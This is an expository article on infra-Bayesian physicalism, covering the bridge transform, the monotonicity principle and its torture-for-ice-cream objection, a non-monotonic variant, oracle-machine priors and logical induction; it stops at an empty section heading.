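Let G be the agent's program, which takes a history h of observations and actions and outputs the next action, G(h). The set R includes programs that compute G(h) for each history. In an example Kosoy gave to Filan, an agent considers whether it will see a red room and imagines lifting either its left or its right hand on seeing one. These are two possible outputs of G for the same input. If the physical world differs between the two cases under a hypothesis, the world runs G with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the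 agent will see a red room. There may also be hypotheses under which the world runs G with both a red room and a green one, giving the agent two futures, one for each colour. If the world never runs G under a hypothesis, the agent can more or less ignore that hypothesis when deciding what to do.

The set α determines whether the world runs G on a given history, but not how many times. Kosoy defended this by asking what would count as two copies of an AI. Two servers in different rooms might clearly seem to be two copies, and perhaps so would two servers side by side. But a single computer might compute every byte twice to guard against errors, or have thicker wires than another computer. It is hard to find a principled point in this series at which two copies become one.

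Someone might run G on a history of events that never happened, and an agent that had to allow for this at every step could not learn from its memory. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible for G's action on a history only if the world has also run G on every earlier part of that history and G took the actions that the history records. Their agent also has a computer for running experiments, and any results from it in the history must be correct. To evaluate a policy, the agent considers the pairs (y, α) in which G follows the policy on all histories that meet these conditions, whatever G does on the others. Kosoy and Appel regard this definition as tentative because they had proved only one result that supports it.

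### Why a program may always be running

For the unreliable screen, the probability that r does not run was at most 1/2, but the probability that r runs has no such upper limit. This asymmetry holds for every hypothesis and is related to how detailed Φ's description of the world is.

Suppose a computer runs r with its screen switched off. If Φ describes only the screen, the physical state it describes is the same whatever r outputs. If Φ also describes the memory chips, that state depends on r's output, which shows that r is running. Kosoy and Appel want a more detailed description to narrow the agent's beliefs without contradicting them, so a belief based on the screen alone must allow that r is running.

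The definition ensures this. If we take any θ in Br(Θ) and move some of its mass from a triple (y, α, x) to (y, α′, x), where α′ is a subset of α that still contains y, the membership condition still holds. In the substitution condition, a smaller set can only make more mass disappear, so each η_s stays the same or shrinks. Since Θ contains every contribution smaller than any of its members, the changed θ is also in Br(Θ). This property is called downward closure. We can keep shrinking α until it contains only y, which means that the world runs every program in R. An agent can therefore never be certain that a program does not run, although it can be certain that one does.

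Downward closure affects what a physicalist agent can want. Its loss L(y, α) depends on the outputs of programs and on which facts about them the world encodes. The loss cannot depend directly on the physical state, because each hypothesis has its own Φ. Kosoy explained to Filan that an agent that wants paperclips needs a model of physics in which one can define a paperclip. The agent then wants the world to run computations of this model that contain many paperclips, so it values a simulated paperclip as much as a real one.

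Whenever a hypothesis allows α, it also allows every smaller set that contains y, and the agent plans for whichever of these has the highest loss. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if its loss were

L_max(y, α) = max L(y, α′), over all α′ ⊆ α that contain y.

If α grows, the maximum covers more sets, so L_max cannot fall. A larger α means the world encodes fewer facts about programs, so with the outputs held fixed, the agent never benefits when fewer programs run. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. They require L itself to obey it, since any loss function that violates it would lead to the same choices as one that obeys it.

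In the screens example, one agent loses 1 if r does not run, and another loses 1 if r does run. Their worst-case expected losses are as follows.

| What the screen shows | Agent that wants r to run | Agent that wants r not to run |
|---|---|---|
| r's output | 0 | 1 |
| r's output with probability 3/4, otherwise the opposite | 1/2 | 1 |
| A random digit | 1 | 1 |

The agent that wants r to run has a reason to make the screen more accurate, but the agent that wants r not to run regards all three screens as equally bad, so it has no reason to replace one with another.

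For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, the principle makes death the worst possible outcome. Suppose such an agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It may prefer either colour, but seeing neither room must be at least as bad as seeing one, and seeing one at least as bad as seeing both. In Kosoy and Appel's selfish loss function, the agent's best-off version determines the loss. If the world stops running G, the function assigns the loss of the worst possible continuation of the agent's life. For an agent that cares about other people or things, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about.

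### Computations that are worse than nothing

Most people believe that some lives are so bad that it would be better if nobody lived them. The monotonicity principle rules out this preference. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (Matolcsi, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which an agent can create a person and torture him for a hundred years in return for a child getting an ice cream. Matolcsi assumes that each additional identical copy of the torture adds less badness than the one before. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has not observed, so it acts as if countless copies of this torture were already taking place, perhaps inside quarks. One more copy then makes almost no difference. The agent does not assume hidden copies of the child's enjoyment, because these would be good. It therefore accepts the offer.

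Matolcsi concludes that the problem affects infra-Bayesianism in general. Kosoy replied beneath Matolcsi's post that it arises only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. This seems right, since a prior over ordinary ultradistributions can include hypotheses that rule out hidden torture, and an agent with such a prior would give some weight to the harm. In physicalism, however, the bridge transform adds the possibility of hidden computations to every hypothesis, so no choice of prior can solve the problem.

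Kosoy and Appel had raised the difficulty themselves and listed four possible responses. The one they found most plausible is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans are not perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be. Another is that something is wrong with the formalism. A third is that an agent can never be sure what death will bring, because it has never died, so it may prefer death to a terrible life because it gives some probability to an afterlife. The last is to accept the principle and its consequences.

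The idea about an afterlife can reproduce the preference but not the usual reason for it, since people can think it better not to create a life of torture without expecting anything after death. Explaining the preference by human imperfection leaves a practical problem, because an AI built on this theory would lack a preference that its users have.

Kosoy and Appel argue that this might do little damage. An AI that acted on a user's preferences, altered to fit the principle, would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would have only those options if something had already gone terribly wrong. According to Matolcsi, Kosoy has also argued that an AI would create little suffering because it could use the same resources to create happiness. That argument does not help in the ice cream case, where the torture brings a small benefit and the agent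 has no better option. In a later review of the theory, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it and said that every known solution required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

### A version without the monotonicity principle

Kosoy later worked out a version of the theory that avoids the principle, and Ogren presented it in 2025. It defines a hypothesis directly on pairs (y, α), without physical states. As before, a pair can have mass only if y is in α. If we apply any function s to the tables and delete the mass that ends up outside α, the result must also belong to the hypothesis. For example, if a hypothesis allows table 1 to be correct while α = {1, 2, 3}, it must also allow tables 2 and 3 to be correct with the same α. An agent therefore cannot be sure that 7 × 9 = 63 if nothing in the world computes it. Also, if a program has two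 possible outputs and a second program runs only when the first outputs 0, the world must run the first program too.

To construct such a hypothesis from beliefs about Γ × Φ, which include beliefs about physics, Ogren uses what he calls the conservative bridge transform. It starts with Br(Θ) and keeps only the maximal contributions, meaning those whose mass one cannot increase, or move to larger sets α, without leaving Br(Θ). It then applies every substitution s to them and fills in the result so that it is again closed and convex and contains all smaller contributions. In effect, Ogren assumes that a program does not run unless Θ implies that it must.

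In the new version, the agent that wants r not to run has worst-case expected losses of 1, 1/2 and 0 for the three screens, instead of 1 for all of them. The other agent's losses do not change. An agent that wants to prevent a computation can therefore have a reason to act. A selfish agent can also now care about versions of itself other than the best-off one.

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the maximal contributions but regarded it as an easy way out. They expected it to conflict with the requirement that more information narrow the agent's beliefs, and it does. Ogren gives an example with only one physical state. If the agent knows nothing about r's output, the conservative transform implies that r certainly does not run. If the agent then rules out one of the two outputs, the transform implies that r certainly does run, which the agent's earlier beliefs excluded.

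A more detailed description of physics can have the same effect. In the example of the computer with its screen switched off, the conservative transform implies that r does not run if Φ describes only the screen, but that it does run if Φ includes the memory chips. The original transform left both possibilities open when Φ described only the screen.

Kosoy and Appel suspected that this kind of conflict would make it harder for an agent to learn. This is still unknown, and Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents the biggest remaining gap. An agent can learn from observation that the world depends on a program's output, but it cannot rule out such a dependence at some finer level of detail by observation alone. In the new version, an agent can be confident that a program does not run, but much of that confidence has to come from its prior.

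## Building the prior from oracle machines

Kosoy and Appel defined physicalist hypotheses but not their prior probabilities. They briefly discuss the prior in their 2021 article, while defining a measure of a program's intelligence. The measure compares the program's policy with policies drawn at random from a baseline distribution. If only one random policy in 1,024 has an expected loss at least as low as the program's, the program scores 10 bits. The expected losses depend on the prior over hypotheses, and Kosoy and Appel remark that it makes sense for both this prior and the baseline to be simplicity priors. They leave defining a Solomonoff prior for physicalist hypotheses to future work, and list it among the problems they considered more or less formalized already.

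A few months later, Kosoy told Filan that such a prior was not hard to construct, but did not name the older post that contained the idea. The post on the grain of truth problem fits the description, since it builds a prior over convex sets from oracle machines and weights the machines by length. Its hypotheses concern an agent's observations, and Kosoy did not explain in either place how to adapt them to computations and physical states, so any such adaptation is a reconstruction.

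### The definition in the older post

The grain of truth problem arises for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which plans with a version of the universal prior. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so when two AIXI agents interact, neither has a correct hypothesis about the other. An agent with limited computing power has the same difficulty with a rival as powerful as itself. It may still notice that the rival obeys certain rules, and Kosoy wanted a prior whose hypotheses express such rules and leave everything else open.

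In the ordinary, fully specified case, a hypothesis is a program that receives the history of observations and actions so far, together with an endless sequence of coin flips, and prints the next observation. Kosoy requires the program to halt with probability one for every history. Requiring it to halt on every sequence of flips would be too strict. For instance, a program can produce an event with probability 0.6 by comparing the flips with the binary digits of 0.6 and stopping at the first difference. This takes two flips on average, but the program never stops if the flips match every digit, which has probability zero.

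For an incomplete model, the program M also has an oracle O, which may be any set of whole numbers, and M must halt with probability one whatever O is. If we fix O, M becomes an ordinary environment μ_O. The hypothesis that M expresses is the set of all averages of these environments, with any weights on the oracles:

Θ_M = closed convex hull of {μ_O : O is any set of whole numbers}.

Adding every smaller contribution turns this set into an ultradistribution. This leaves all the worst cases unchanged as long as losses are never negative.

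Short programs of this kind can express the incomplete models discussed earlier. For the even-bit rule, M queries the oracle once for each pair of bits and prints the answer twice. For the machine that breaks down with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, M queries the oracle once and simulates a breakdown with probability 0.6 if the answer is yes and 0.3 if it is no. Averages of these two cases cover every probability in between.

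The weight of M is 2^(−|M|) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all qualifying programs, so the weights add up to one. Kosoy combines the hypotheses by picking one environment from each Θ_M and averaging them with these weights. The prior is the set of all averages that can be formed this way.

The worst-case expected loss under this mixture is the weighted sum of the worst cases under the individual hypotheses. If no loss is negative, no single term can exceed the sum, so a hypothesis Θ_M with weight w satisfies

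Θ_M(f) ≤ (1/w) × (worst-case expected loss of f under the mixture).

Kosoy does not state this inequality, but it follows directly from the definition and is the counterpart of dominance. It is much weaker than the universal prior's bound on log loss, which grows by only one bit for each extra bit of program length. Here each extra bit doubles the factor 1/w, which can reach about a million for a 20-bit program. The inequality is therefore of little use unless the loss under the mixture is very small.

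Kosoy proved no theorems about the prior in the post and presented it as the start of a research programme. The main conjecture is that if the true environment lies in one of the sets Θ_M, the agent will converge to a policy that does about as well as the knowledge expressed by Θ_M allows, even if no program in the prior describes the environment exactly. Kosoy hoped to derive results about games from this, since each player would only need a correct but incomplete model of the others.

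The agent in the older post also differs from a physicalist agent in that it minimizes its greatest possible regret, a rule Kosoy takes from Savage. Regret is the agent's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss it could have had by knowing the true distribution. Suppose a breakdown costs 1 and has a probability between 0.01 and 0.6, and insurance costs 0.5. An agent that minimizes its worst-case expected loss buys the insurance. But if the probability is 0.01, the regret from buying is 0.49, while the regret from not buying is never more than 0.1. Under Savage's rule, the agent randomizes and buys with a probability of about 0.17, which keeps the expected regret below 0.09 in every case.

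Kosoy rejected the worst-case rule in that post. An agent that faces slot machines with unknown payouts can never guarantee more than the lowest payout, however well one machine has paid so far, so the rule gives it no reason to prefer any of them. The objection depends on a single hypothesis covering all possible slot machines. As with expensive insurance, a prior that also contains narrower hypotheses gives a worst-case agent something to learn. The prior is constructed the same way under either rule, because the construction only produces sets of distributions.

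### From observations to physical states

The simplest adaptation to physicalist hypotheses uses the table y as the oracle. M can look up the output that y lists for any program in R, flip coins, and then print a physical state x from a finite set Φ. Let φ(y) be the distribution of x given y. Each member of the hypothesis comes from choosing any probability distribution over tables, drawing y from it, and then drawing x from φ(y). The hypothesis expresses complete ignorance of what programs output but specifies exactly how the physical world depends on those outputs.

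Kosoy and Appel analyse hypotheses of this form as a special case, without considering how long a program must be to generate them. One example is the screen that shows r's output with probability 3/4. The corresponding M queries r, flips two coins, and prints the opposite of r's answer if both land heads.

Some physical facts, such as the particles' initial arrangement, are unknown for reasons unrelated to programs. To leave these open, M needs a supply of unspecified bits in addition to the table. Kosoy later sketched a prior with the same ingredients, in which machines use tables as oracles and have separate tapes of random and "ambiguous" bits. That prior differs because its machines determine which tables belong to α instead of printing a physical state, but it supports the idea of keeping the table separate from other unknowns.

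If R is finite, the table is a finite string that an ordinary Turing machine could read as input. Oracle machines are needed only when R is infinite, because no machine could read an entire infinite table before starting work.

Filan asked how much work it takes to specify which physical situations correspond to which programs. Kosoy replied that the prior should be non-informative. Some hypotheses link a program to the physical world in one way, some in another, and some not at all, and the agent uses evidence to choose between them. In the reconstruction, each possible link belongs to a different M. Since M must contain a description of r to query it, links to complicated programs generally have lower weights.

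M can query a program that the world does not run, because the steps by which M produces a state are not part of the world that M describes. Suppose M queries r, discards the answer and always prints 0. The physical state is then the same whatever r outputs, so the bridge transform allows the probability that r does not run to be as high as one. The following table compares four machines, assuming that r outputs 0 or 1 and that the agent knows nothing about which.

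| What M does | Total variation distance between the states for the two outputs | Highest probability that r does not run |
|---|---|---|
| Queries r and prints the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Queries r and prints the opposite with probability 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Queries r and prints 0 regardless | 0 | 1 |
| Runs r's code itself, without a query, and prints the result | 0 | 1 |

If r in fact outputs 1, the machine in the last row prints 1 even for tables that list 0 as r's output. The physical state does not depend on the table, so the hypothesis gives the agent no reason to think that r is running.

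This creates a difficulty for hypotheses about physics. The shortest program that produces the history of a cellular automaton may simply simulate the automaton, without making any queries. The history is then the same for every table, and the hypothesis does not imply that the world runs any program, including the agent's own. The agent would largely ignore the hypothesis when deciding what to do, even if the automaton contained the computer running the agent.

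M could instead look up the agent's action in the table whenever the simulated computer is about to act. But M would then have to describe where in the automaton the computer is, which comes close to the bridge rule that physicalism was supposed to make unnecessary.

Alternatively, M could look up the output of a program T that computes the automaton's next state, and print it. The physical state would then encode T's output. It would also encode the agent's action if the action affected T's output and the hypothesis ruled out every table in which the two disagreed. One of Kosoy and Appel's loss functions relies on such a link, since in it the agent influences the world only through the relation between its own program and the program that computes the physics. The simplest adaptation cannot express this link because it allows every table.

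### Machines that never finish

If M must halt whatever the oracle answers, as in the older post, every table leads to some physical state, so M cannot exclude any of them. One remedy is to let M run forever on the tables it should exclude. Those tables then get zero probability, and the others are unaffected. For example, to require that one program's output be the exclusive-or of two others, M queries all three and loops forever unless the answers fit. This change would also bring the construction closer to Solomonoff's universal prior, which includes programs that stop producing output.

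However, a worst-case agent treats missing probability as an outcome with zero loss. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to open a valve, and losses lie between 0 and 1. Leaving the valve shut costs 0.2 under every hypothesis. Hypotheses with a total weight of 0.7 imply that opening it costs 0.25. The remaining weight of 0.3 belongs to machines that look up the agent's action and run forever if the action is to open the valve. The expected loss from opening it is therefore

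0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.175.

The agent opens the valve, although every hypothesis that describes the consequences implies it should not. An agent that maximized non-negative rewards would be biased in the opposite direction, because the missing probability would count as zero reward.

The distortion is at most the combined weight of the machines that run forever, multiplied by the largest possible loss. It also tends to be temporary. If the agent opens the valve and keeps observing, these machines assign no probability to anything it sees, so they don't influence what it does next. But this doesn't help if opening the valve once does irreversible damage.

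A hypothesis can have the same effect without a machine that runs forever. If it rules out every table in which the agent opens the valve, it leaves no probability for the policy of opening the valve, so that policy has zero loss under the hypothesis. For this reason, Kosoy has said in reply to a question about the theory that an agent's counterfactuals make sense only if it has Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour.

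One way to ensure this would be to require that, for every policy, M finishes with probability one on at least one table in which the agent follows that policy. Kosoy and Appel do not state such a condition. The exclusive-or machine satisfies it if the three programs are unrelated to the agent, but the machines that run forever when the agent opens the valve do not. The condition also allows the link between T and the agent's program, as long as each policy has a table in which T's output agrees with what the agent does.

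M can also rule out tables without running forever if it prints the table along with the physical state. The oracle then supplies only unspecified bits. In the exclusive-or example, M reads two of them, prints them as the outputs of the first two programs, and prints their exclusive-or as the output of the third. This construction is the older post's definition with pairs (y, x) in place of observations, so it is probably the closest to what Kosoy had in mind.

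For finite R, this version can express everything the simplest adaptation can. For any M that looks up entries in a table and always halts, a slightly longer program can first fill in a table with unspecified bits and then proceed as M does. But a machine that prints tables could print only tables in which the agent leaves the valve shut, so the condition about policies is still necessary.

Neither version gives M an easy way to find the right tables to exclude. To link T to the agent's program, M would have to establish that the physics computed by T contains a computer running this program. M might search for a proof of this, but with enough computing time it could also compute what the agent will do and exclude every table in which the agent does anything else. This would violate the condition about policies. Kosoy notes in the older post that one can limit the time, memory, coin flips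 or oracle queries available to M, which suggests a partial remedy. If M has less computing power than the agent, it cannot in general predict the agent by running its code. But it might guess an action and exclude every table with a different one, so the condition would still be needed.

### Infinitely many programs

Solomonoff's prior covers every program, but Kosoy and Appel work with a finite set R, and Ogren still takes Γ to be finite in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. If R contains every program, each table has infinitely many entries. This causes little difficulty for M, which consults only finitely many entries before it halts. It is more of a problem for the bridge transform, which tests a belief by applying functions s that replace one table with another.

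A natural requirement for s in the infinite case is continuity, which here means that each entry in the new table depends on only finitely many entries in the old one. Kosoy found that a definition based on continuity alone has problems. In 2023 Kosoy proposed a more restrictive structure, called a profinite field space, in which each entry in the old table may also affect only finitely many entries in the new one. For example, a function that copies r's output into every other entry is continuous but fails this second requirement. Kosoy's note defines the structure but does not work out the bridge transform for it.

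Infinite sets of physical states cause a separate problem. Suppose a pointer on a dial is at 0.5 if r outputs 0, and at 0.5 + 1/n if r outputs 1. For every positive whole number n, the pointer's position shows r's output, so the world certainly runs r. As n grows, the two positions approach each other and coincide in the limit, where r need not run at all. Kosoy and Appel prove that such jumps cannot occur if all the sets are finite, because the bridge transform is then continuous. For infinite sets, they expect only a weaker form of continuity to hold, which permits such jumps.

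In a prior over programs, M can specify any n, and no measurement of limited precision can distinguish a very large n from the limit. The agent may therefore give weight to hypotheses that make the same predictions about everything it could measure but differ on whether r is running.

### Mixing the hypotheses

To evaluate a policy, the agent has to combine all its hypotheses into a single belief. Kosoy and Appel first apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis, then drop the physical states, and only then average the results. If ζ(i) is the prior weight of hypothesis Θ_i, and B_i contains the beliefs about pairs (y, α) that remain when one ignores x in Br(Θ_i), the combined belief is

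B = Σ ζ(i) B_i.

One reason for this order is that each hypothesis has its own Φ, so the hypotheses may have no common set of states to average over. But the pairs (y, α) mean the same thing under every hypothesis.

Even when two hypotheses share the same Φ, averaging them first can lose information. In an example from Kosoy and Appel, r outputs 0 or 1, and the physical state is a single digit, again imagined on a screen. Under hypothesis A the screen shows r's output, and under hypothesis B it shows the opposite digit. The world certainly runs r in both cases.

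If we average A and B with equal weights before applying the transform, the result includes one distribution in which r outputs 0 and another in which r outputs 1. In both, the screen shows each digit half the time. The digit no longer has to depend on r's output, so the transform allows r not to run. An agent that loses 1 if r does not run would then have a worst-case expected loss of 1, compared with 0 if we apply the transform to A and B separately.

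Kosoy and Appel prove that transforming first always gives a belief at least as precise as averaging first. They also prove that the order makes no difference if the hypotheses share no physical states. Labelling each state with its hypothesis always ensures this. With these labels, the possible states in the example are A0 and B1 if r outputs 0, and A1 and B0 if r outputs 1. No state is possible for both outputs, so the world certainly runs r.

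Under the universal prior, a program that flips a fair coin and then imitates program A or program B makes the same predictions as an equal mixture of A and B. In the physicalist version, a machine that flips a coin and then behaves like machine A or machine B represents a different hypothesis from the mixture of the two, unless it includes the result of the flip in the physical state. Treating something as a random event in the world, rather than as uncertainty about which world the agent is in, can therefore change which programs the agent believes are running.

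The hypotheses in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* are already about pairs (y, α), so an agent can average them directly. Kosoy notes that any average of hypotheses that meet that version's conditions also meets them.

### Choosing a policy in advance

To evaluate a policy π, Kosoy and Appel keep only those contributions in B whose mass lies entirely on pairs (y, α) in which the agent's program G follows π, on the histories for which it is responsible. The loss of π is the highest expected loss among these contributions. If a weighted average gives no mass to a pair, neither does any of its components with a positive weight. One can therefore apply the restriction to each hypothesis separately, and the total loss of π is

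L(π) = Σ ζ(i) L_i(π),

where L_i(π) is the worst-case expected loss of π under hypothesis i. Kosoy and Appel give the definition only for the mixture as a whole, but this sum follows from it.

The agent chooses the policy with the lowest total before observing anything, and it never changes the weights. Kosoy explained to Filan that the agent still responds to evidence in practice, because different hypotheses guide its actions in different circumstances.

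For example, suppose an agent will enter a room and then either press a button or leave it alone. Under hypothesis A, which has a weight of 0.8, the room is green, pressing the button costs 0.6 and leaving it alone costs 0.2. Under hypothesis B, with a weight of 0.2, the room is red, pressing costs 0.1 and leaving it alone costs 0.5. If A is true, the world never runs G with a red room as input, so the action that π prescribes for a red room has no effect on A's term in the sum. The best policy is to press the button only in a red room, and its total loss is

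0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18.

In a red room the agent therefore acts exactly as if it had ruled out A, although A still has four times the weight of B.

The same formula limits the influence of hypotheses under which the world runs G on a very large number of histories. Such a hypothesis is compatible with almost anything the agent might see, so no observation makes it irrelevant. But Kosoy and Appel point out that its term in the sum usually changes little from one policy to another, because nearly everything happens whatever the agent does. So it has little effect on which policy is best.

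Kosoy also described to Filan a simple guarantee that this method should provide, although Kosoy and Appel had not proved any bounds on the agent's loss. Suppose the agent can do an experiment that reveals which hypothesis is true without adding to its loss. One policy is to do the experiment and then follow the best policy for the true hypothesis. Every term L_i(π) is then as low as if the agent had known from the start that hypothesis i was true, so no other policy can have a lower total. By the same reasoning, if the agent can run a program on its computer without adding to its loss, it should do as well as if it had always known the output.

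The exact values of the positive weights matter only when experimenting adds to the agent's loss. Suppose an experiment adds a loss of 0.01 under every hypothesis and lets the agent avoid a loss of 0.5 under one of them, which has weight w. The experiment reduces expected loss only if 0.5 × w > 0.01, or w > 0.02. A weight of 2^(−5), about 0.031, is enough, but 2^(−6), about 0.016, is not, so one extra bit in the length of M can determine whether the agent ever tests the hypothesis.

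## Sets or single probabilities for unknown program outputs

An oracle machine whose answers are unspecified can leave a program's output completely open. People usually have a more definite opinion about a calculation they have not done. For example, many would give a one in ten chance that a distant digit of π is 7. An agent could likewise assign probabilities to every unknown output, which would make each of its hypotheses a single probability distribution instead of a set of distributions.

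A commenter on Kosoy and Appel's post asked whether ordinary probability theory would be enough. Kosoy replied that it would not, because with a single distribution the bridge transform implies that, "more or less, all programs are always running", and the comparison of policies also fails. Kosoy gave no proof there, but one follows quickly from the definition.

### What goes wrong with a single distribution

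Let r be a program that outputs 0 or 1, and suppose that nothing in the physical world depends on it. One physical state is enough, so we can leave x out. The agent gives each output probability 1/2, so Θ contains every contribution with a mass of at most 1/2 on each output.

Take any θ in Br(Θ). Let u be the mass it gives to α = {0, 1}, where r does not run. Let v₀ be its mass on output 0 with α = {0}, and v₁ its mass on output 1 with α = {1}. Now apply the substitution that replaces every table with 0. All of u ends up on output 0, v₀ stays where it is, and v₁ disappears because 0 is not in {1}. Since Θ must allow the result, u + v₀ ≤ 1/2. Replacing every table with 1 gives u + v₁ ≤ 1/2 in the same way, and the two inequalities add up to

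2u + v₀ + v₁ ≤ 1.

If θ is a full probability distribution, then u + v₀ + v₁ = 1, so u must be zero. The agent concludes that the world runs r, although nothing in the world depends on r. If the agent knows nothing about the output, Θ allows a mass of up to 1 on either output, so both limits rise from 1/2 to 1 and u can be as high as 1. The agent then no longer has to conclude that the world runs r, which is the sensible result.

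The same holds for any number of programs and any probabilities. A full distribution θ in Br(Θ) must match the agent's single distribution exactly. If θ gave mass to a table y together with an α that also contained another table y′, we could move that mass from y to y′, giving y′ more mass than Θ allows. So every α contains just one table, and the world runs every program in R.

Kosoy's "more or less" is needed because Br(Θ) also contains contributions with missing mass. In the example, u = 1/2 with v₀ = v₁ = 0 passes every test. The missing half counts as zero loss, so this contribution determines the agent's choice only if the loss when r does not run is more than twice the loss when it does. Suppose the loss is 1 if r runs and 1.8 if it does not, and the agent can make a computer run r, which adds 0.1 to the loss. An agent that knows nothing about r's output has a worst case of 1.1 if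 it starts the computer and 1.8 if it does not, so it starts the computer. An agent that gives each output probability 1/2 has a worst case of only 1 if it does nothing, so it leaves the computer off.

The problem with policies arises when the agent discards the contributions to expected loss from cases in which it does not follow the policy it is evaluating. Suppose its single distribution assigns probability 0.1 to taking the left road and 0.9 to taking the right road, and that the loss is 1 on the left road and 0.2 on the right. The agent then calculates an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the left road and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the right. It takes the left road, which is worse, because it thought it was unlikely to do so. A Bayesian would divide each figure by the probability of taking that road to recover the true loss, but this is impossible for an action that has probability zero.

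The argument shows that the bridge transform needs sets, but it does not rule out an account of running programs that uses probabilities. By Kosoy's informal test, r need not run in the example, because the world would look the same whatever r's output. Ordinary conditional probabilities can establish this as long as both outputs have nonzero probability. The transform gives a different result because it treats a definite probability as knowledge about r. Kosoy and Appel's defence for facts that an agent has learned does not extend to probabilities, because an agent that has guessed "one in ten" has stored that guess in the world, not the digit.

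Kosoy and Appel also use single distributions for part of the table. In what they call a Turing environment, the agent has a probability distribution over the outputs of all programs unrelated to it, and complete ignorance about its own policy. They prove that a selfish agent with this hypothesis assigns each policy the same loss that a Cartesian agent would. Under the transform, all the unrelated programs may well count as running, but a selfish agent cares only about whether its own program runs. So within this theory, the agent has to leave open its own actions and the output of any program whose running matters to it, but a single probability can be harmless for the outputs of other programs.

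### Logical induction

There are good reasons to assign probabilities to unknown outputs. Garrabrant and colleagues write that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture. A belief that leaves the conjecture entirely open cannot represent that increase in confidence. They would also distrust anyone who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9.

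It is hard to say what makes one set of probabilities better than another before the answers are known. The traditional criterion is that nobody should be able to sell the agent a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the agent doesn't know can sell the agent such a combination, so only a logically omniscient agent could meet this criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the criterion by limiting the bookmaker's computing power.

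"Logical Induction" treats the agent's probabilities as prices. Each sentence of a formal language, such as "program r outputs 1", has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the agent publishes a price for each share, and a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell at these prices, and its running time can grow at most polynomially with the day number.

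A trader's holdings have one possible value for each way of assigning truth and falsehood that is consistent with the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower limit over time but no upper limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the sentence is proved, then makes 50 cents a day without risk. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit its prices.

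Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Each day, their algorithm merges a growing number of traders into one and looks for prices at which the merged trader cannot profit (Kosoy's forecasting theorem for incomplete models borrowed this method). Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price, no price would be stable. But a trader whose orders change continuously can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither.

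Several properties follow from the criterion, usually because a violation would hand some trader an endless profit:

- **Convergence.** If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Every price therefore settles down, and the limits form a consistent probability distribution.
- **Calibration.** If sentences priced at 30 cents turned out to be true 80% of the time, a trader could buy them all and make about 50 cents on each. The strongest results of this type require prompt feedback about which sentences are true.
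- **Speed.** Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs, and no general proof of the pattern exists. The price of "its output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 by day n, long before anyone could finish the calculation.

If no fast method predicts the digits of π, a logical inductor's probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) also shows that, for a sequence of bits the axioms don't constrain, a logical inductor's probabilities dominate the universal prior in the limit. A single computable procedure can therefore learn about mathematics and, given unlimited time, predict such bits almost as well as Solomonoff's predictor.

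Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical. It wastes computing time, does not select which questions to work on, and has poor bounds on how long its prices take to become good.

Logical induction has a more basic gap for a physicalist agent, which is that it contains no account of which programs a world runs. A probability of 1/2 for "r outputs 1" is compatible with a world that runs r on every computer and with one that never runs it. A logical inductor could also assign a probability to "this world runs r", but only after someone had defined running in the formal language, which is the purpose of the bridge transform. Kosoy's test also needs both outputs of r to remain open, whereas a logical inductor gradually rules one out. Once there is a proof that r outputs 1, the probability of "r outputs 0" goes to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear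 how well their method handles questions about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true.

### Learning from a computer

Kosoy takes a different approach to logical uncertainty. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism deals with it to some extent, and does better if the agent also has a computer on which to try out programs. Kosoy calls this setup Turing reinforcement learning, after the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Physicalism builds on this setup and, in Kosoy's view, uses its treatment of logical uncertainty to work out where in the world the agent is, without adding anything to that treatment.

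The agent can run a program for a limited time as one of its actions, and it observes the result. Under the agent's prior, the computer gives consistent answers. A hypothesis can then describe part of the environment as behaving like the output of a certain program, without specifying that output. If the agent needs the output, it can run the program.

This changes what a simplicity prior can achieve with limited computing power. Suppose a short program predicts the environment correctly but takes an hour for each prediction, which is too slow to be useful. A much longer program makes the same predictions in a second. The agent can learn from relatively few observations that the short program is right, because the prior gives shorter programs more weight. Learning the same thing directly about the long program would take far more observations. But the agent can run both programs when its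 computer is idle, learn that their predictions match, and then use the fast one. By learning this mathematical fact through experiment, the agent avoids needing the extra observations of the outside world.

Kosoy judges such an agent by its regret, and doubts that it needs formal proofs to keep regret low. Kosoy has since suggested that mathematics may even be easier to learn about than the physical world. An agent cannot in general learn about the physical world safely, because some experiments do irreversible damage. Running a program is an experiment the agent can repeat, provided that the program has no side effects and the agent has plenty of computing power.

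### A bet on a digit of π

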